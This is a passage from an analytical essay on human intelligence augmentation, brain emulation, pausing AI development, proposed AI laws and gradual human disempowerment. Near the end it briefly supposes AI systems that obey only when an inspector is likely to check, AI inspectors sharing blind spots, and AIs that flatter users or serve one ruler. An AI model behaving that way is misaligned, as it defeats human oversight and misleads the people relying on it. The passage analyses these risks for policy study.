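Schons's optimistic estimate is that the first human emulation will arrive by the late 2040s, with an error of 20 to 50 years, and cost tens of billions of dollars. Bostrom and his colleague Anders Sandberg had earlier estimated about even odds of a human emulation by 2064, as cited in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Schons also expects the first emulations to be generic, because scientists will have to combine data from many brains. Such emulations wouldn't help any existing person keep pace with AI.

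AI could speed up the work, but someone would still have to slice, stain and photograph the tissue. The forum memo calculates that scanning one human brain in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes, even with much better optics than the best current pipeline uses. It estimates that emulation would take at least six months, and more likely over a year, even if superintelligent AI arrived tomorrow and took over the research. People would therefore fall behind AI in ability first and have to catch up afterwards.

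Once emulation worked, it would remove two of the obstacles in the race model. An emulated mind would not be limited by the size of a skull, and it could be upgraded as quickly as software, without waiting for a child to grow up. This is the strongest argument for replacement, and no other route to augmentation offers as much.

However, the first emulations would be very expensive. The forum memo estimates that running one person at normal speed would take about 20,000 of the GPUs that AI companies use. It projects that the world will have the equivalent of 100 million of these by the end of 2027, enough to run 5,000 people if none were used for AI. Running all eight billion people would take 1.6 million times that much computing power, or about 21 doublings. Better software would reduce the computing power needed, but it would also make AI cheaper to run.

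### Would it be the same person?

Whether replacement counts as humans keeping pace depends partly on whether the person survives it. Chalmers divides this into the questions of whether the new system would be conscious and whether it would be the same person.

To address the first, Chalmers imagines replacing a brain's neurons one by one with parts that behave in exactly the same way, so the person acts normally throughout. Consciousness might disappear suddenly, fade out or remain. If it disappeared suddenly, a single neuron would make the difference between being conscious and not, which seems very unlikely. If it faded, the person might see only in black and white while still describing the colours of a sunset and sincerely believing that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds it hard to believe that anyone could be so wrong about their own experience, so he concludes that consciousness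 would remain.

In his argument about identity, Chalmers imagines a man called Dave who has 1 per cent of his brain replaced each month. After one month he is surely still Dave. If each month's Dave is the same person as the last, then the fully artificial Dave after 100 months is the same person as the original. Anyone who disagrees must say either that some small replacement kills him or that he dies by degrees. Chalmers replies that our bodies replace much of their matter over the years, and we don't usually think this is slowly killing us.

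He is less sure about scanning. If the original Dave walked away from the scanner, most people would call him Dave and the computer version a copy. It is hard to see how killing the original would turn the copy into Dave. Chalmers leans towards thinking people could survive such a scan, but would hesitate to have one. Other philosophers are divided. In a 2009 survey of 931 of them, 38 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that a person would survive a teleporter that destroyed the body and rebuilt it from new matter, and 31 per cent thought the person would die.

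*Mind uploading* (Pigliucci, 2014) is a reply to Chalmers in the same book. According to a summary published by IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, Pigliucci thinks an uploaded mind probably wouldn't be conscious, and that even if it were, the original person probably wouldn't survive. He has compared consciousness to photosynthesis, which a computer can simulate in great detail without making any sugar.

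Chalmers accepts that a simulation can lack properties of the thing it simulates. A simulated rainstorm isn't wet, for example. But a simulated computer does compute, and he thinks consciousness is more like computing than like wetness, mainly because of the neuron-by-neuron argument.

That argument assumes that artificial parts can copy everything relevant that neurons do, which is still an open empirical question. Even if they can, the person's behaviour wouldn't show whether they were still conscious. Someone whose consciousness had faded would also say that everything felt normal, because the new parts would produce the same words. Chalmers predicts that most people would accept replacement once their friends had gone through it and seemed fine. He is probably right, but their acceptance would be weak evidence that their friends were still conscious.

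How much this matters depends on the goal. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that emulated minds could help protect humanity from dangerous AI even if they were unconscious or were different people from the originals. But someone who hopes to become the machines' equal won't achieve that if the resulting mind is a different person.

Copying a brain exactly would also leave its abilities unchanged, so the person would have to change further to match AI. Chalmers thinks the original person could survive a complete redesign if each step left enough psychological continuity with the one before. But if each upgrade preserved 98 per cent of what someone cares about, about 13 per cent would be left after 100 upgrades. Each version might recognise the previous one as itself, while the first might see almost nothing of itself in the last. Even if that counts as survival, it is doubtful that it counts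 as humans keeping pace.

### Minds that can be copied

People might choose their upgrades carefully, but competition could favour those who didn't. Sotala and Yampolskiy survey several versions of this argument. The economist Robin Hanson expects employers to copy emulated workers who are good at their jobs and agree to be copied. The copies would inherit this willingness, so it would spread.

Copying could spread quickly. Suppose that 999 out of 1,000 emulated people refuse to make copies, while the other one and all its copies double in number every month. After ten months they are a slight majority, and after twenty they are 99.9 per cent of the population, without anyone having changed their mind or used violence. The high cost of running each mind would slow this down at first, but it would also make the competition fiercer, since whoever earned the most could rent the most computers.

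Minds might lose a lot as they become more productive. The researcher Carl Shulman suggests that competition would favour copies that didn't mind being deleted when their work was done. Bostrom points out that humour, love and parenting helped our ancestors survive but might be useless to an emulated worker. He also imagines people handing over one skill after another to unconscious software modules, because anyone who refused would fall behind, until they no longer experience anything.

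The roboticist Hans Moravec thinks emulated humans would face this pressure even if they never competed with each other. Because human minds evolved for a very different world, he expects that AI systems designed for computers would outperform emulated humans unless the emulated humans became radically non-human too.

Sotala and Yampolskiy are less pessimistic. They note that each generation's values have differed from its parents' values, and that the effects of selection might not be as bad as they seem. Laws could also limit copying, though only if the people who wanted such laws still had enough influence to enforce them.

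They think emulation is best used to gain time. A trustworthy research team could run much faster than everyone else and work on making AI safe. Ten researchers at 100 times normal speed would do 1,000 years of work in one year. But if the computing power needed rose in proportion to speed, they would need 20 million GPUs, a fifth of the stock forecast in the forum memo for the end of 2027. A team with such an advantage would also have enormous power over everyone else.

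### Unfinished emulations

Benson-Tilsen regards emulation as riskier than the biological methods. One reason is that partial success could produce dangerous AI. Researchers might discover how brains learn long before they could copy a particular person. They could then build a brain-like system without any person's memories and make it as large as their computers allowed.

The size of this risk is uncertain. The forum memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation research would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day on average, because neuroscience now contributes little to progress in AI. But a small average effect is consistent with a small chance of a major discovery. If researchers found out how people learn so much from so few examples, AI companies would want to use it.

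Benson-Tilsen also worries that an emulation's values could drift away from human ones. The regions beneath the cortex strongly influence what people want and care about, and their cells are more varied, so they would be harder to model. Scientists might get the cortex right first and produce a mind that reasons well but has distorted motives. Where they lacked data, they would probably try different settings and keep whichever worked best, and tests of reasoning are much easier to write than tests of kindness. An emulated surgeon could pass every medical exam but no longer care whether her patients lived, and an employer who looked only at her exam results would be willing to make many copies of her.

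## Slowing AI so that augmentation can catch up

At the speed AI is improving now, no method of making people themselves much smarter looks likely to arrive in time. Some advocates of augmentation accept this and want to halt or slow the development of advanced AI and use the extra years to make people more capable.

### Two aims for a pause

Some supporters of this plan hope that people could catch up with AI and then keep pace with it permanently. Others hope only to produce people clever enough to work out how to make advanced AI safe, which wouldn't require anyone to match AI's abilities.

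*If Anyone Builds It* rejects the first aim and favours the second, but it calls augmentation "no substitute for putting a halt to AI R&D", so on this view the world needs both augmentation and a halt. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the book with Nate Soares, has suggested delaying AI and having much smarter people solve alignment, the problem of making an AI reliably do what people want. Benson-Tilsen describes this plan in *HIA and X-risk part 1* and largely agrees with it.

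People could stay level with AI permanently only if AI's progress were permanently limited. If they caught up during a pause, AI would start doubling again when the pause ended, while a living brain would eventually reach its ceiling. The limit would also have to be very strict. In the race model with a 20-year lag, people stay at half of AI's level or higher only if AI doubles at most once every 20 years. If AI now doubles every four months, regulators would have to slow it sixtyfold, permanently.

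Making AI safe is a smaller job. A few thousand people might be enough, and the pause could end when they had finished. But raising average children to an IQ of 150 would add little. If IQ follows a bell curve, perhaps three million people alive today already score that high, so 10,000 more would enlarge the group by only about 0.3 per cent. Amplification would have to take some people well beyond today's best researchers, which is why Benson-Tilsen's target is an IQ as high as 205.

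He also argues that a pause only delays the danger, so someone must work on a lasting solution as well. If amplification is the only such solution, getting it a year sooner is worth as much as making the pause last a year longer. For example, if the smarter people need 30 years and the pause lasts 25, the world is exposed for five years, and either change would reduce that to four.

### The value of ten years

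Benson-Tilsen used a yearly-risk calculation to defend embryo research, and the same calculation shows how much a pause could matter. The table extends it to lower yearly risks and adds the chance that no dangerous AI appears within 40 or 50 years.

| Yearly risk | Chance of reaching year 40 | Chance of reaching year 50 | Gain from a solution ten years sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 66.9% | 60.5% | 6.4 points |
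| 2% | 44.6% | 36.4% | 8.2 points |
| 5% | 12.9% | 7.7% | 5.2 points |
| 10% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1.0 point |

The gain is never much above 8 points. When the yearly risk is high, the world rarely lasts long enough to use the solution, and when the risk is very low, the extra ten years aren't very dangerous.

In this model, a pause helps far more than faster research. If a pause cut the yearly risk from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, the chance of reaching year 40 would rise from 13 per cent to 67 per cent, about ten times the gain from finishing the research ten years early. But a pause only makes the wait for a solution safer, and people would still have to find one.

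All these gains depend on amplification making AI safe. If it had only a one-in-four chance of doing so, the 5.2 points would shrink to 1.3. The calculation also assumes that nobody else would solve the problem first. If ordinary researchers made AI safe in year 30, a solution in year 40 would add nothing.

The assumption of a constant yearly risk is also doubtful, given how fast AI is improving. If the risk were 20 per cent a year for the first ten years and 5 per cent a year after that, finishing in year 40 instead of year 50 would gain only 0.9 percentage points.

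### Would smarter people bring dangerous AI sooner?

Smarter people could speed up AI research as well as safety research. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen makes this case against his own project in more detail than most of his critics have. He assumes that intelligence amplification would be available to anyone, because restricting it to good people would be unfair and probably impossible. He gives several reasons why AI research might benefit more than safety research.

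Finding new ways to build AI depends heavily on difficult ideas, so extra brainpower would help a great deal. This research needs only ordinary computers, which makes it hard to regulate. The large companies that train today's models depend less on such ideas, but they have the money to recruit brilliant people. They might also hurry if they expected smarter rivals to replace them or shut them down.

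Regulation would gain less from amplification, because it depends on explaining the danger, persuading people and negotiating, and most of the politicians and voters involved would be adults who had missed the chance to be amplified.

Safety research might also gain less from augmentation than AI development would. People who build AI can try many ideas at once and quickly see which ones work. Benson-Tilsen thinks the hardest safety problems will show up only in systems that nobody has built yet, so researchers have to reason about them one step at a time. That takes patience, humility and good judgement, which IQ tests hardly measure. He compares a more capable but no wiser humanity to a three-year-old who suddenly has an adult's strength but not the self-control.

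A small change to his calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose ordinary researchers would make AI safe in year 50. Amplified adults join them in year 30 and double the speed of safety research, so they finish in year 40. The yearly risk starts at 5 per cent, but from year 30 the amplified adults may also speed up progress towards dangerous AI.

| Progress towards dangerous AI from year 30 | Chance that the safety work finishes first |
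|---|---|
| Same speed as before | 12.9% |
| Twice as fast | 7.7% |
| Three times as fast | 4.6% |

Without any amplification, the chance would also be 7.7 per cent. If smarter people speed up both kinds of research equally, they bring the outcome forward without improving the odds.

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that speeding up everything equally would not change how events turned out, so the effect of cognitive enhancement depends on what it speeds up most. Enhancement would probably bring AI sooner, but he leaned towards thinking it would still help. Developers can build AI partly through trial and error and better hardware, whereas controlling a superintelligent machine requires people to foresee problems, and intelligence is especially useful for that.

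Benson-Tilsen relies on a similar argument. A team can learn from a failed attempt to build a powerful AI and try again, but it may not get a second chance if it builds one it can't control. People have to get control right the first time by thinking it through, so he expects extra intelligence to help safety more than AI development.

He also uses the reversal test from Bostrom's work on enhancement. If making people smarter would increase the danger, would making them less smart reduce it? Benson-Tilsen thinks it clearly wouldn't, and that today's level of intelligence is unlikely to be exactly the safest. The first claim is less obvious, because if people had been less able since 1950, they would probably have taken longer to build powerful computers, and AI would be further away. He concedes that laws and institutions have adapted to people as they are now, which would give the current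 level of intelligence some advantage even if it is arbitrary.

His other replies concern motives. If millions of geniuses were already curing diseases and inventing ways to produce cheap energy, AI companies would find it harder to justify taking risks for the same benefits. Smarter researchers would also see the danger more clearly, and AI developers who now dismiss outsiders' warnings would find it harder to dismiss warnings from people who plainly understood AI better than they did.

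But many developers already understand the danger. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) points out that the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all signed a statement that advanced AI poses a risk of extinction. They have continued to build it, which Aguirre blames on a race in which each company and country thinks it would use the power best. Even a brilliant chief executive who fully understood the danger might keep building for fear that a rival would get there first.

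A reader commenting on *HIA and X-risk part 2* raises a similar doubt about very intelligent people in general. Millions of people have an IQ above 145 and most have by now heard warnings about AI, yet almost none work on the problem, so high intelligence may do little to help people choose the right problem. The comparison isn't quite fair, since most of those people have other careers and may reasonably think they have nothing to add. Still, it is a reason to expect only a small share of amplified people to work on AI safety.

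Benson-Tilsen answers that if society steers its cleverest people into dangerous work, that is a serious problem, and one hard enough to need more brainpower to solve. That may be true in the long run, but it doesn't help in the years after amplified people start work and before society changes.

The size of the gain matters as well. He suggests that safety research mainly needs more extremely smart people, while AI research can also use many who are only somewhat smarter. A rise of 5 IQ points across the population could therefore help AI companies more than it helps safety research, even though everyone would be better off in other ways.

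Amplification looks most likely to reduce the risk if a firm pause is already in force when the people it makes smarter start work. They would then find fewer well-paid jobs speeding up AI and have more time to make it safe. Even so, one of them might find a way to build dangerous AI with so little computing power that regulators wouldn't notice.

### Growing together

In December 2026 the researcher Vie McCoy resigned from OpenAI to work full-time on "coevolution", the idea that people and AI should become more intelligent together. In a statement that Huffman (2026) quotes in *Coevolution*, McCoy asks developers to pace the progress of the most advanced models and people to make themselves superintelligent too. McCoy argues that neurotechnology should come first, because smarter people could then make a better-informed decision about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design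 their own successors.

McCoy fears that people will end up "ruled over by machines (of loving grace)" but doesn't expect them to go extinct, a view McCoy sums up as "p(zoo) rather than p(doom)". *OpenAI Researcher Resigns, Warns Humanity Could Be Ruled by Machines* (The Intellectualist, 2026) explains that humanity might survive and even prosper but lose the ability to govern itself. McCoy is therefore mainly concerned with people's influence, although the remedy is to raise their ability.

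Coevolution combines both aims of a pause, which are to use the extra time to make a better decision and to become superintelligent alongside AI. The first is more realistic because it could succeed without people matching AI. The second would run into the limits of the brain. McCoy grants that the human mind may not scale forever, but thinks it absurd to suppose it has already reached its ceiling. That is probably right, but the brain may have much less room to improve than AI does.

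McCoy correctly adds that today's AI could help with the neuroscience, so developers wouldn't need to build anything more powerful for that. The larger difficulty is making recursive self-improvement wait until people are smarter. No implant has yet made a healthy person better at reasoning, so developers would be waiting for a technology that nobody knows how to build.

Huffman, a software engineer, is sceptical for other reasons. He can imagine wanting a mathematics chip connected to his brain, but not an internet connection, and he doesn't see how anyone could enforce rules that kept coevolution from ending with humans in a zoo or doomed. A pause in one country might also let another take the lead. A reader of Huffman's blog objects that people who want to slow AI never mention other countries, though some do.

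### Limits on the pace of AI

Aguirre has one of the most detailed plans for stopping AI before it surpasses people. He defines artificial general intelligence as the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and argues that this combination makes a system able to replace people and hard to control. A program that designs proteins, for example, may be superhuman, but it can't take up other tasks on its own. He argues that governments should "close the gates" to systems that have all three properties and encourage powerful tools that don't.

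He proposes four measures:

- Developers would have to measure and report the computing power they use.
- Governments would set hard caps on the computing power for training and running AI, partly through security features in the chips.
- Developers of the most dangerous systems would be strictly liable for harm, so a victim wouldn't have to prove that they had been careless.
- The most capable systems would need guarantees of safety and control before anyone built them, while simpler ones would face lighter rules.

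Aguirre thinks enforcement is practical because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. International agreements would follow. He doesn't rule out building more powerful systems later, once people understand them well enough and humanity as a whole has decided to go ahead.

His plan, which would augment people through tools, fits badly with genetic amplification. To show that humanity can decide against a technology, he lists some it has already restricted, including nuclear weapons, "the bioengineering of humans, and eugenics". Benson-Tilsen wants to keep a ban on advanced AI while relaxing restrictions on changing human genomes. A public cautious enough to accept the ban might well want to keep those restrictions too.

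American politicians have begun to propose limits on AI. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, according to Fortune (2026). The most developed proposal in Congress is the SAFE AI Act, which is still only a discussion draft, sponsored by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy.

The draft would let CAISI, the government's centre for AI standards, make companies set and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the resources used to develop them. It could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". In *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Hashim writes that these powers would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before any use, even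 internal. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people.

The draft's weakness is its timetable. The government could issue emergency orders to halt dangerous models almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. If AI doubles every four months, it would double four or five times before then. A power to limit growth also leaves the limit up to officials, who might choose one that barely slowed AI.

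SB 27, a bill introduced in California on 8 December 2026, would act sooner. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain its two main mechanisms, which would start on 1 April 2027. They support the bill and have advised one of its sponsoring organisations.

The first mechanism caps the share of computing power that the largest developers may use for advanced AI research. The second sets a waiting period after a developer finishes changing a model. During that period, the developer can test and sell the model but can't use it to automate research on the next one.

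The waiting period would give AI research a delivery lag of its own. If AI's ability doubles every four months, a six-month wait would leave researchers using helpers with about a third of the newest model's ability. If the ability starts to double every month, the permitted helpers would have only a sixty-fourth of it. The rule therefore becomes stricter as progress gets faster, and it weakens the loop in which each better model helps to build the next.

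The bill has a serious loophole, because neither limit covers models trained with fewer than about 10²⁵ calculations. Training methods keep improving, so a new model below that threshold may be better than an older, larger one, and a company could use it for research without waiting. Independent checks of how companies divide their computing power would begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap. The bill doesn't yet specify the size of the cap or the length of the waiting period.

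Lifland and colleagues hope that SB 27 might gain "a year or so", which they call quite optimistic. They worry that it will come too late, since one of them thinks there is an even chance that AI will surpass human AI researchers by May 2027. They would use the extra year to seek federal and international limits and to do more safety research, but a year would be far too short to raise a smarter generation.

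### How long a pause would have to last

The table gives rough guesses of the time from December 2026 until the first adults with strong amplification. Most assume much more funding than these fields have now.

| Route | Length of pause | What would happen in that time |
|---|---|---|
| AI tools | None | People already use them, but their own reasoning need not improve |
| Genetic selection, optimistic | 20–30 years | 5–10 years of research, then 15–20 for children to grow up |
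| Genetic selection, cautious | About 50 years | A slightly modified generation grows up before scientists attempt a large change |
| Brain implants | 30 years or more | Electrode numbers double every three years until an implant has a million, and trials follow |
| Drugs, editing or new cells for adults | Probably decades | Scientists find out what to change, one slow experiment after another |
| Emulation | At least 20 years, perhaps 70 | Scientists learn to scan and run a human brain |

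A comment under *HIA and X-risk part 2* gives the optimistic genetic estimate and suggests that $200 million to $1 billion might be enough to develop the technology. Another commenter gives the cautious estimate and calls it a wild guess, but it reflects a sensible concern that parents and regulators may refuse to try a 50-point change before they have seen how children with a small change turn out.

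These are the times until the first few people are ready, and those people would then need years to make AI safe. If that work took ten years, the optimistic genetic route would need a pause of 30 to 40 years. Keeping pace with AI in ability would require amplifying most of the workforce, so the pause would have to last until at least 2075.

A pause would immediately help people to keep contributing. If developers paused when AI was right 90 per cent of the time, the careful reviewer would keep improving its answers for as long as the pause lasted, without any change to her brain. Scientists could also keep using existing models to study brains and genes. A pause that banned existing models too would protect human work more completely, but it would slow augmentation.

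Keeping a pause in place for decades would be difficult, because an election, a war or fear of a rival's secret project could end it. For a pause to have an even chance of lasting 25 years, the annual risk of collapse must stay below 2.7 per cent; for 50 years, it must stay below 1.4 per cent. If the risk were 10 per cent a year, only about one pause in fourteen would last 25 years.

Computing caps would also get harder to enforce. Suppose that each year, better methods halve the computing power needed to train a dangerous model. After 20 years it would take about a millionth as much, so a project that now needs a million chips could run on one. Regulators can find a giant data centre by its demand for electricity, but they can't inspect every computer. A pause long enough to raise a smarter generation would therefore have to restrict research into better methods as well as hardware, and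 that generation would be the best able to get round the restrictions.

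## How humans could keep influence through a gradual transition

Even if no pause held and AI became more capable than people, people might keep their influence, just as hospital trustees do without being able to read a scan. Under the test in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people who delegate decisions are still in charge if they can change the goals, the rules and who has authority. The loss of that power is permanent once they have no realistic way to regain it, however numerous and rich they are.

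Suppose a hospital's trustees let an AI system schedule scans, then choose treatments, and finally set the budget. Each step saves money, and the trustees keep the legal right to switch the system off. Fifteen years later, the hospital no longer employs any doctors who could take over, so the trustees can't use that right without killing patients.

### Does a slow transition protect people?

Slow change gives people time to notice mistakes and correct them. A country that votes every four years would hold ten elections during a 40-year transition, but perhaps none during one that took six months. The researcher Tom Davidson makes a similar argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. If an AI or a small group seized power suddenly, people might not see the danger until it was too late to respond. They could study a gradual loss of influence with AI's help while it happened, so he thinks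 much of the work on it can wait.

Power is also more likely to stay spread out in a slow takeoff. *BCIs and the ecosystem of modular minds* predicts that many companies would stay close to the frontier, making it unlikely that one AI system would dominate everyone. But it also predicts that this competition would displace people, because AI systems can copy themselves almost instantly while people take decades to raise the next generation.

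People might also fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) complains that most stories of gradual decline treat the public as onlookers. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on AI. The workers whom AI now threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the textile workers were. Countries would also respond differently, so Jedlička doubts that the whole world would decline in the same way.

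This is a fair correction, but the weavers lost. A strike works only while the employer needs the strikers, and the screenwriters had more success because studios still needed people to write scripts.

### How institutions could stop needing people

In *Position*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) named this process gradual disempowerment. They argue that economies, cultures and states have served people tolerably well because none of them could function without people. If machines do the work better and more cheaply, that reason for serving people disappears, even if no AI tries to seize power.

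Employers replace people wherever AI costs less. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) expects people to lose work first to others who use AI. One translator with good software might do the work of five, so she would still contribute, but her four colleagues would have to find other jobs. Later the software may do the work without her. Companies also hand decisions to AI, because a firm that waits for a manager's approval loses orders to faster competitors.

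Davidson replies that if AI does all the work, the income will go to the owners of capital, who are human and can have AI invest it for them. He accepts that this could leave a small fraction of people with nearly all the economic power. His reply is a good answer to the claim that everyone would lose influence, but it offers little reassurance to people who live on wages.

Culture changes for a different reason. In the past, a set of beliefs could last only if the people who held them stayed alive and productive. The Shakers, a Christian group that forbade its members to have children, dwindled from several thousand to a handful. Once machines can do the work and spread the ideas, beliefs that harm people no longer die out this way.

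Davidson expects people to keep control of culture as its customers. He thinks they will choose what to watch and copy neighbours who are flourishing rather than those who have ruined their lives. In *Also very rough response*, a discussion thread, Kulveit answers that culture shapes what customers want. He suggests that anonymous social media accounts run by people with almost no money can influence even Elon Musk's thinking.

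Another reader in the thread is more hopeful. The French court read Voltaire, even though he attacked it, because no writer on its own side was as witty. If AI makes witty writing cheap to produce, people who defend human interests could pay for only 1 per cent of everything published and still be as entertaining as their opponents. That seems plausible, provided recommendation software lets people find their work.

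The state needs citizens to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars. *Position* (2026), a separate paper that proposes taxing AI use, compares a government funded by AI revenue to one funded by oil. Both have less reason to care what their citizens want. The paper goes too far in saying that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Saudis are fairly well off on average but don't elect their government, so their country is a better example of people living comfortably without political influence. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which supports the paper's advice to pass the tax early, while governments still depend on their citizens.

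Davidson doubts that the people at the top would lose power, because honest AI advisers would warn them. Kulveit points to His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which collects British taxes in the name of a king who has almost no say in them, though medieval kings had a great deal. A reader objects that kings didn't lose this power without noticing. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I, and his son James II lost his throne. The history is good evidence that a title can outlast the power behind it, but it gives little reason to think that rulers lose power without a fight.

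Kulveit and colleagues think losses of human influence in the economy, politics and culture reinforce each other. When AI companies earn most of the money, they can pay for more lobbying and more of what people read. Voters who constantly hear that AI should decide things may elect politicians who agree, and those politicians may remove the rules that kept people involved. In *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit complains that listeners often accept the economic part of the argument but then focus on its details, such as whether machines will ever give better massages, instead of considering the effects on the state and culture.

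One of Kulveit's co-authors thinks that the economy and culture could easily pull each other away from serving people. Davidson replies that the economy, culture and the state all start out serving people, and asks why they wouldn't reinforce each other in doing so. *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* questions that starting point, because institutions may not serve people very well even now. If they don't, people have less to lose but also weaker means of correcting problems.

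Davidson guesses that if developers learn to make AI reliably do what people want, all humans losing influence is about a tenth as likely as a few people gaining extreme power, or as a catastrophe from AI that developers failed to align. He also made the strongest opposing case he could and found it more convincing than he had expected. In this scenario, around 20 companies compete to sell AI that flatters its users. People come to think it is fine for AI to use resources for its own ends, and those who want honest warnings become a shrinking minority.

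### Richer, with a smaller share

People can gain in absolute terms while their share of the economy falls sharply. Suppose human output is 90 units a year and grows by 3 per cent annually, while AI output is 10 units and grows by 30 per cent.

| Year | Human output | AI output | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 5 | 104 | 37 | 74% |
| 10 | 121 | 138 | 47% |
| 15 | 140 | 512 | 22% |
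| 20 | 163 | 1,900 | 8% |

After 20 years people produce 81 per cent more than they did at the start, and their output never falls along the way. Anyone who looked only at living standards would see steady progress. People would also produce more than half of all output for the first nine years, so the decline in their share might not look urgent.

If augmentation raised the growth of human output from 3 per cent to 10, the human share after 20 years would be 24 per cent instead of 8, but it would still be falling.

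People can have influence without producing anything, as a hospital's trustees do, and a prisoner who sews uniforms has no say in how the prison is run. A falling share of output still matters because people who produce less of what others need have less to bargain with, so their influence has to rest on something else, such as property or votes.

### Will the economy still need human work?

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which enough computing power can do any job. Restrepo, an economist who advises Anthropic, calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, as with energy production. Other work, such as hospitality or literature, is supplementary. In the model, AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, alongside people or alone, because leaving any kind entirely to a fixed number of humans would hold back everything else.

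In the simplest version, where all work is a bottleneck, total output becomes

Y = A(Q + H).

Here Q is the computing power available, H is the computing power needed to replace all human workers, and A is the output per unit of computing power. Total wages are A × H, so labour's share of income is H/(Q + H). If H and Q are both 100, workers receive half of all income. If Q rises to 9,900, they receive 1 per cent, although their wages haven't changed.

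Restrepo also argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AI. Any group of workers could in principle move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so workers as a whole must earn at least that much. He admits that the argument fails if the zone has to compete with data centres for scarce resources such as land. It also assumes that workers would be free to set up such a zone, which would depend on their influence. The argument applies only to total wages, and the wages of people with a particular skill can drop suddenly when AI takes over the last task that needed it.

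Today the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped working. In the future Restrepo describes, "we would not be missed". Strikes would then have no power, even if everyone was well paid.

Other economists expect human work to matter for much longer. Suppose each hospital patient needs one scan and an hour of nursing. Even if AI reads the scans instantly and for free, the hospital can treat only as many patients as its nurses can look after. Economists call the nursing a weak link. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models the American economy on this principle and finds that, within individual tasks, the productivity of machines and other capital has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of workers. Automation has therefore helped mainly by moving tasks from workers to machines, whose productivity grows faster.

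Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by the two economists, shows that the split of income between labour and capital depends heavily on whether the last few tasks are automated. If machines can eventually do everything, labour's share falls towards zero, as in Restrepo's model. If some essential tasks, such as nursing, always require humans, capital's share falls towards zero instead, because the workers who do those tasks are scarce.

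The model implies a slow change. According to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), it predicts that AI will raise output by only 4 per cent by 2040, and that an explosion in growth may become detectable after 2100. Even in the model's fastest scenario, annual growth reaches 13 per cent by 2040. The blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts at least 30 per cent by then, because its author thinks automation will come sooner. At 13 per cent the economy would double in a little under six years, and at 30 per cent in less than three.

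The post's criticism is strong because AI already does much of the research at leading AI companies, a task that until recently looked hard to automate. Weak links also don't make the transition safe. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that they delay the benefits of AI but may bring the dangers forward. A chain fails if any link breaks, so someone who uses AI to break one, such as the banking system, can do great damage.

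### Conditions for keeping influence

People would have the best chance of keeping their influence if five conditions held, though each could fail: their work stays scarce, they own or govern the AI, they can check what it does, augmentation is widely available, and no rival can gain by dropping human involvement.

People have influence when they can withhold work that the economy needs and machines can't do. They lose this influence when machines learn the last essential tasks, and even before then it may protect only a few people. If the economy came to depend on 50,000 technicians in chip factories, those technicians could strike very effectively, but teachers and drivers couldn't.

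Ownership could replace wages as a source of influence, and Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource and sharing out the returns. But owners depend on the state to enforce their property rights. One of Kulveit's co-authors notes that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, whereas a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. If everyone lived on dividends, everyone would be as vulnerable as the pensioner. When the co-author wrote, most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Davidson took this as a sign that power would concentrate among those who could invest. Even shareholders may have no real say in what a company's AI does.

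Voters could govern AI without owning it. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a kind of company through which AI agents could hold property under human owners. It answers the worry about disempowerment by noting that people will still elect representatives and regulate AI. Redistribution could help those who lose their jobs. But elections work partly because soldiers, judges and officials would refuse to obey a government that ignored the result. If AI did those jobs, that safeguard would depend on whose orders the AI followed. An AI that obeyed only the president would turn a republic into a dictatorship. Kulveit thinks government AI would more likely serve the institution itself, and people would only rubber-stamp its decisions.

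Owners and voters can govern well only if they can find out what the AI is doing. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expects human checking to become the scarce resource. People would state what they wanted, machines would do it, and a shrinking group of overworked experts would vouch for the results. The danger is a "Hollow Economy", in which official output rises sharply while people get less and less of what they wanted.

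Human review can make a good AI's answers worse, but people can check whether it obeys instructions without correcting every answer. Suppose the hospital's system ignores the order to put children first in one case out of 50. An inspector who examined 200 randomly chosen cases would have a 98 per cent chance of finding at least one violation. Sampling therefore avoids much of the problem of human slowness. It fails if the inspector can't recognise a violation, or if the system can tell which cases she will examine and obeys only in those.

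A second AI used as the inspector may share the first one's blind spots. If each misses 10 faults in 100 and their mistakes are unrelated, only about 1 fault will get past both. But if they learned from the same data and 8 of the 10 faults they miss are the same, 8 will get past both, while the hospital believes it has had two independent checks.

Widely available augmentation would help people understand what they were voting on. If only some people could afford it, they would gain at the expense of the rest. Unequal access to good AI advice could just as easily have this effect. Suppose the richest tenth of the population owns 60 per cent of all wealth and has AI advisers who earn it 10 per cent a year, while everyone else earns 5 per cent. If nobody spends any of the gains, the richest tenth will own 86 per cent of all wealth after 30 years. A government could give every citizen a good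 AI adviser, but companies could still buy more powerful ones.

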